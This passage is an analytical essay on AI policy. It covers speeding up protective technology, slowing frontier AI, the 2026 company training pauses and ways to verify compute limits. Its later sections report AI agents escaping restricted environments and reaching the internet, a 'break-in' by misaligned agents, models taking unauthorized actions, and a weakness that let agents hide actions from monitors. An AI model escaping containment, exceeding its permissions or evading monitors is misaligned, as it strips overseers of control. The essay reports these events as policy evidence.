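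Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology, or regulating its use, may be possible. Differential progress requires nothing more, provided the delay doesn't hold up the countermeasure equally. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are too intertwined for people to suppress only the harmful ones, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Even a delay of that length would close many of the exposure windows in the earlier examples.

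The view that the order of arrival is fixed is most convincing when one technology depends on another. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that attack and defence often don't depend on each other in this way, so people can choose which to develop first. AI has examples of both. Researchers can't train a detector on videos from a generator that doesn't exist yet, so that kind of detector will always come second. Signed camera records rely on digital signatures, which are decades older than convincing synthetic video, so camera makers could have introduced signed records before such video existed.

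Drago also objects that no evidence could refute the determinist view. If people fail to develop a technology, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that they will develop it later. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning this way, arguing that its benefits would take decades or centuries to appear and that one generation of restraint is therefore weak evidence. Their explanation may be right, but it leaves no way to test the theory within the few years that matter for AI policy.

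Drago's historical cases are mixed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though people could have pushed carts by hand. This is better evidence that people can leave an invention unused than that they can choose what to invent. It is still relevant to protective technology, which often exists for years before most people benefit from it.

### When have people changed the timing?

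Solar power is the standard example of a protective technology that public support brought forward. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls 20% with each doubling of the volume shipped, so it halves after about three doublings. That takes about six years if subsidies make the volume double every two years, and about twelve if governments cut the subsidies and each doubling takes four years. Solar power becomes cheap either way, but the delay prolongs carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

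Governments have both delayed and sped up the arrival of cheap solar power. According to Science|Business' *how cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago*, some policymakers knew in the 1970s that solar could compete with fossil fuels if it received enough investment. The United States then cut vital programmes, European governments ignored ambitious recommendations, and the technology floundered for a decade or more. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, credits the later fall in price to a sequence of policies in five countries. It recommends that governments support new technology, help knowledge spread, and build markets. It thinks the same approach could work for other small, mass-produced products.

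The price curve alone doesn't prove that subsidies made solar panels cheaper. Advances in other industries might have lowered prices each year, and the lower prices might then have increased sales. Public support also didn't help every design equally. *Technology (Non)Emergence*, a historical study of investment in solar power, finds that the industry took several decades to emerge after the first commercial products, and that silicon and thin-film panels fared very differently.

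Barnett and colleagues think energy is too easy a test, because a society that gives up one source can use another at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison for AI, since nothing else offers the same military power and many countries built them despite international opposition. This is a serious objection to plans that depend on everyone giving up a decisive advantage. It is less relevant to plans for faster vaccines or better monitoring tools, which require money but no other sacrifice.

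People can slow a technology without banning it. Nielsen thinks it plausible that opponents of nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. On this view, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. Nielsen leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity. Nuclear power stations emit very little carbon dioxide, so the opposition may have held back a substitute for a more harmful technology.

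The United States tried and failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. It classified encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. Sandberg explains that people could easily copy the algorithms and send them abroad over the internet. The policy also targeted a dual-use technology, since the encryption that worried the police now protects bank accounts and medical records.

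Blinding laser weapons are a more successful case. Countries agreed to prohibit them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. But some countries have developed weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly avoid the agreement's restrictions.

Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Training a leading AI model takes huge data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but once a company publishes the model's parameters, people can copy it as easily as encryption software. Demand is strong at both stages, which makes a ban harder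 to sustain.

Some parts of the supply chain are also hard to replace. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed the company to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival could eventually copy the machines, but might need well over a decade.

Large programmes have sped up technologies too. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the first Moon landing forward by at least a decade. He considers both poor models for ordinary policy, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

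### Acting before the effects are clear

People can influence a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when they know least about what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies, customers and laws may depend on it. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology.

In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers. If military censors in the Cold War could miss the value of this work, a charity that funds AI research will probably misjudge some projects too.

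Waiting reduces such mistakes, but it also reduces what a correct decision can achieve. Suppose a funder can change a technology's arrival by four years today, by two years if it waits three years, and by half a year if it waits six. Its chance of judging correctly whether the technology is protective rises from 55% to 80% and then 95%. If a wrong judgement does as much harm as a correct one does good, the expected benefit is

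shift × (2p − 1)

where p is the chance of being right. The result is 0.4 years today, 1.2 after three years and 0.45 after six. With these invented figures, the funder does best to wait a while, but much worse if it waits until it is nearly certain. It could also start with small grants that it can easily stop.

Sandberg thinks a technology's risks are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Quantum computers meet the first condition. A sufficiently powerful one could break nearly all of today's encryption systems, and researchers knew this long before anyone could build one. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are therefore working to introduce encryption that quantum computers can't break. Scams written by language models met the second condition, since people could foresee them by extrapolating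 from the abilities of earlier models.

### How can funders speed up protective technology?

One willing funder can be enough to speed up a protective technology, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require everyone to hold back. Suppose ten funders decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of rejecting a good project. The chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If ten laboratories also decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of rejecting a dangerous project, the chance that all ten reject it is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But having many independent funders also means that one of them will probably pay for a project that only seems protective.

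Money also works better in some fields than in others. Sandberg draws on earlier research into technological fixes to argue that a fix is most likely to succeed if it acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and it improves an existing technology. Indoor air filters meet all three conditions. Alignment research has trouble meeting the second, because a model that passes its tests may still behave badly elsewhere.

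Grants pay researchers before anyone knows whether their work will succeed. They suit early research, where a funder can't yet describe the result it wants. They also have political advantages, because scientists resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. But the funder bears the cost of failure, and researchers may relabel existing work to qualify.

A prize pays only for results. The funder announces a goal and a test, and the competitors decide how to reach the goal. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, the three winning teams shared $8.5 million. A prize needs a test that competitors can't easily game. Prizes also favour teams that can pay their own costs until the prize is awarded. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $4 million can justify spending at most $400,000, unless it also values the publicity or can sell what it builds.

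An advance market commitment is a promise to help pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company must spend $300 million to develop an antiviral drug that costs $2 a dose to make. Once the drug exists, governments might bargain the price down to $3, and 100 million doses would then earn only $100 million above production costs. The company can foresee this and may never start. If a sponsor promises to add $5 a dose, the same sales earn $600 million. Even with a 60% chance of success, the expected return is $360 million, which is more than the development cost, and the sponsor pays nothing if the drug fails.

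In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward future purchases of vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A similar promise could create a market for software that screens DNA orders, as long as the sponsor could specify in advance how well the software must work. Setting that standard is harder for tools that detect deception in AI models, because researchers don't yet agree on a reliable way to test them.

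Developers can also prepare datasets and software before AI models are good enough to use them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting data for automated alignment research and building the programs through which people would use new tools. Suppose this work takes eight months and a suitable model will exist in month 12. A team that starts in month 4 finishes as the model arrives, eight months before a team that waits for the model. The early team may waste some of its work if the new model turns out not to need the software. Data that helps AI do alignment research may also help it do capability research.

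Reserving computing power for safety similarly means making the decision before the need arises. If a safety team has to ask for chips each week, it competes with products that earn money. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend building support early among the people who will divide up computing power once AI can do much of the research.

A public promise of resources for safety research does not guarantee that the researchers will get them. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received computing power on that scale. Such a promise would be more credible if an outside auditor could check whether it was kept or if the company faced a penalty for breaking it.

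Rules can create demand for protection that customers would not buy on their own, as the European rules did for text watermarks. They also give firms that make compliant tools a market they can plan for. But companies have a reason to buy the cheapest tool that satisfies the law, so a weak standard can create a large market for tools that offer little protection.

### How much are funders spending?

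The UK's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. By February 2026, its funding had grown to about £27 million and it had chosen its first 60 projects. Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. The Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old, so the number of projects is a measure of how much research has begun and only weak evidence of how much safer AI has become.

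In the United States, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the AI company, pledged much more in October 2025, committing $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. The announcement did not divide the sum between the two or set a deadline for spending it. In August 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects for others to fund. The proposals include using AI to rewrite critical open-source software in safer programming languages. They don't count as spending until someone funds them.

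These sums are small compared with the AI industry's investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results, and two of them later raised their plans. The Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $35 million) is about 1/20,000 of that $725 billion.

The ratio gives a sense of scale, but the two figures measure different things. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years and that the companies also use for cloud storage, advertising and video. Grants mostly pay for researchers' time over several years. The $725 billion also includes chips used for safety research, while the grant figures leave out the safety work that AI companies fund themselves. A dollar may also achieve more in a small field, where the most promising projects still lack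 money.

Comparing safety and capabilities within the same budget, such as computing power for research, would be more informative. Suppose that only 1% of the $725 billion pays for computing power used in AI research, and that 6% of that goes to safety, the share Anthropic reported for its own research in one week in July. Safety would then receive about $435 million, more than 12 times the Alignment Project's fund. Raising the share to 7% would add about $72 million, twice the fund. The 1% is an assumption and Anthropic may not be typical, but a small change in how AI companies divide their computing power could still outweigh most public grants.

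## Is speeding up safety enough, or must capabilities be slowed?

People can shorten an exposure window by speeding up the countermeasure or by slowing the dangerous capability. One actor can often speed up a countermeasure alone. But a company that stops training its next model may simply lose customers to a competitor that doesn't stop, so slowing a capability usually needs an agreement or a law.

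Speeding up safety is easier than slowing capabilities, but the need for human checking may limit the speedup. Any remaining gap between the two can close only if capabilities advance more slowly.

### Why some people want to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 but is now necessary. One of his reasons is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the other is the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the break-in but more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

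Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. His essay links the term to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026.

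His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

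Christiano and Wiblin make a more urgent case for slowing down. In his November lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stressed that any such number is a personal judgement. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

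*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that make it safer to develop advanced AI. "Safety progress" is the ability to build more capable systems safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, they still need time, so safety progress can fail without restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes his strongest case for having the option to slow down, which a government could build before deciding whether to use it.

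Slowing can also appeal to people who want advanced AI soon. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Suppose a serious accident would lead governments to ban large training runs for three years. A six-month delay would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than about 17 percentage points.

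Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, want to pace AI companies mainly through standards for how they govern themselves. They would also make the companies liable for what their agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that methods for controlling agents can keep up with capabilities, given enough investment and the right policies.

### Objections to slowing down

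Many opponents of a slowdown see AI as a contest between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

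Others suspect that slowing would protect the companies already in the lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has not explained who would control the officials with the power to shut AI down under his plan, and that large companies would write rules to keep small ones out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise predicts that only rich, established companies could afford to comply.

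Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. But a startup catching up with the leaders would face the costs of complying just as it became a serious competitor. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries that many international versions of it would concentrate power. The objection is therefore a reason to limit a regulator's powers and to let courts review its decisions.

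Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Rodriguez (2026) replies that companies could hold off on building more powerful models while people keep using today's, which could still transform science and medicine.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A delay would easily meet that threshold if Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce a serious risk, but not if researchers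 would learn little in the extra time.

### What if rivals don't slow down?

If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if AI could do all of a competitor's research, Rodriguez explains, that competitor might make several months' worth of progress during the pause. A company that slowed down on its own could therefore fall further behind at the time when slowing down mattered most.

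Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, as Freedom Bunker reports. This lead limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction v of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead lasts

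L / (1 − v) months

During that time, American developers make vL/(1 − v) months' worth of progress, so they gain exactly L months for safety work, whatever speed they choose. With a 12-month lead and half speed, for example, Chinese developers catch up after 24 months, when the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress and gained 12 months. A lead of 6 to 12 months would give at most the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

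Gaining more time would require slowing Chinese developers as well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei favours restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and curbing unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the calculation would understate the time gained. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if Chinese developers would have to advance the frontier themselves.

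These measures could also make an agreement harder to reach, because China's government may see export controls as an attempt to keep it behind. Amodei wants both export controls and cooperation on safety. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is a much smaller commitment than limiting what either country can build.

### Would a slowdown only store up progress?

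If factories keep making chips during a pause, developers could use them all at once when it ends. If the computing power available for training tripled every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could use nine times as much as the last one before it, and people would have little time to adapt to the result. Carlsmith lists this kind of overhang among the ways restraint could do harm.

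A government could instead limit the computing power used to train any one model and slowly raise that ceiling. Capabilities would grow in smaller steps while the ceiling held. But chips would still accumulate if production grew faster than the ceiling, so it could be dangerous if the ceiling suddenly failed. Limiting chip production as well would reduce this danger, but it would do more harm to everyone who uses chips for other purposes.

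Slowing could also leave safety researchers with less capable models to study. This was one of Amodei's objections to a pause in 2023. He thought that studying alignment in the models of that time would be like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence because they can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

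His reply is convincing for problems that have already appeared, but weaker for those that may appear only in more capable systems, such as an agent that can conceal complex plans from every monitor. Those problems are a reason to save some of the delay for later. Christiano's proposal partly allows for this, since he wants to use a slowdown now to prepare for a stronger one.

### What happened when companies paused in 2026?

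Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but it weakened that promise in February. In August, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

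| Pause | What stopped | Safety work in the meantime | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for two weeks after the July break-in | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Better isolation of training systems, more monitoring, stronger alignment training | Smaller projects resumed first; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, after it disclosed three incidents in July | External cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | A new monitoring classifier and wider monitoring of agents | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
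| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models | Attacks by AI agents on its own research systems, followed by repairs | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training for its next model | Staff transfers and repairs to more than 18,000 security issues | Training is due to begin in January 2027 |

OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it used the first pause to strengthen its training infrastructure. It had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, OpenAI said the new security work was causing great cost and delay to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold.

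The second pause had a clearer test of success. OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to get out, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access before resuming training.

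Anthropic's summer pause had a narrower scope. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused some of its riskier training environments and built a classifier to monitor them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company designed this classifier so that training would not encourage models to evade it. At the end of August, some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

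These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop some work on their own for several weeks and use the time to improve security, but weaker evidence that they can solve alignment problems this way. Engineers can easily tell when an agent has escaped onto the internet, so they can find a flaw, repair it and try again within days. They have no comparable test to show that a model has safe goals.

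Even the security improvements had limits. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. Just over three weeks later, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

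Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run models, and is moving more than 100 others. Slowing capabilities can also speed up safety in this case, because the same people can do either kind of work.

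Smaller research projects continue during this delay, so it will probably set capabilities back by less than six weeks. Both companies have kept releasing advanced models since September. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), before it paused further general releases. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count. The 2026 pauses therefore delayed particular projects, but there is little sign that they slowed the whole industry.

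### Rules that could slow everyone

An agreement among competitors could spread the burden of slowing down, but it might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a promise to slow capability research as a deal between rivals to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act may prohibit. An existing law that protects some joint research would only partly protect such an agreement. Congress could exempt these agreements, or impose the same limits on every company so that no agreement was needed.

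Rodriguez compares two kinds of limit, a safety checkpoint and a ceiling on computing power. The checkpoint would let a company continue until its model reached a dangerous level of capability, then require proof that the company could control it. The delay would last only until the problem was solved, but the proof would depend on tests that models can increasingly recognise. The model would also already exist, so someone could steal it. The ceiling could take effect before a dangerous model existed, but it would slow safe projects as well, and better training methods would gradually weaken it.

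*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a third kind of limit, a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. AI could then make at most four to six such gains a year, however fast it worked.

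Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 steps a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. This gives safety researchers a head start, a form of differential access. But someone has to distinguish their work from capability research, which is also a difficulty for Forethought's proposed rule.

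The law would also require risk assessments before companies start training new frontier models or using them internally, and would let authorities stop either activity if safeguards were inadequate. American legislation has mostly stalled. Its chances could improve once Democrats control both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may be unreceptive.

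### How could anyone check that others had slowed down?

A company or country has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing too. Slowing capabilities therefore depends on a reliable way to verify what others are training, which is itself a safety-enabling technology. A single government or charity can fund the development of verification tools before anyone agrees to use them.

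Computing power is the most promising thing to check. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. One approach is to track the chips' locations. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position.

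Location checks could show that someone had smuggled a chip into another country, but not what the chip was doing. For that, data centres would have to report how they use their chips. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, which looks different from answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record the purpose of each task, but auditors would still need a way to catch false entries.

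Inspectors could check those records inside the data centre. For example, a developer could save copies of a model throughout training, and inspectors could choose random stretches of the run, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If the records for 5% of the stretches were false, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would work only for runs that the developer had declared, so inspectors would also have to account for all the chips. They would need access to the model and its training data too, which companies and governments want to keep secret.

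Evaluators inside a company can check for problems that chips don't reveal, such as staff ignoring safety rules. METR has begun this work at Anthropic, but Zvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative questions evaluators' independence. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A public body that chose and paid the evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest.

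| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Roughly where a registered chip is | Doesn't show how anyone uses the chip | Technically feasible; Amodei supports a proposed US law, the Chip Security bill |
| Usage reporting | How much computing power each kind of work receives | Developers can mislabel their work | Companies can log jobs now, but have no common standard |
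| Data-centre inspection | Whether records match the equipment and training runs | Requires access to secrets and a complete count of chips | Methods exist in outline, without an international inspection system |
| Third-party evaluators | Whether a company follows its own safety rules | Limited access and doubts about independence | Already at work in leading American companies |

The most developed method is thus the one that depends most on a company's cooperation, and it has only begun to operate in the United States. An agreement with China would need inspections that both governments trusted. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process that would draw on experience with arms control, which has often had to work between hostile countries. Carlsmith thinks a complete halt would be easier to verify than a slowdown in which alignment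 research continued and new models were approved once they were safe. An international body that judged whether a model was safe might have to see its algorithms, and each country could fear that its rivals would copy them.

Algorithms are also harder to monitor than chips, because researchers can develop better methods without a huge data centre. Suppose these methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability every year. After three years, a hidden data centre with one eighth of the computing power allowed under today's limit could train a model as capable as one trained at that limit today. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites, or governments would have to restrict research itself, which would be much more intrusive. Limits on computing power are therefore more likely to give safety researchers a few extra years than to hold capabilities back indefinitely.
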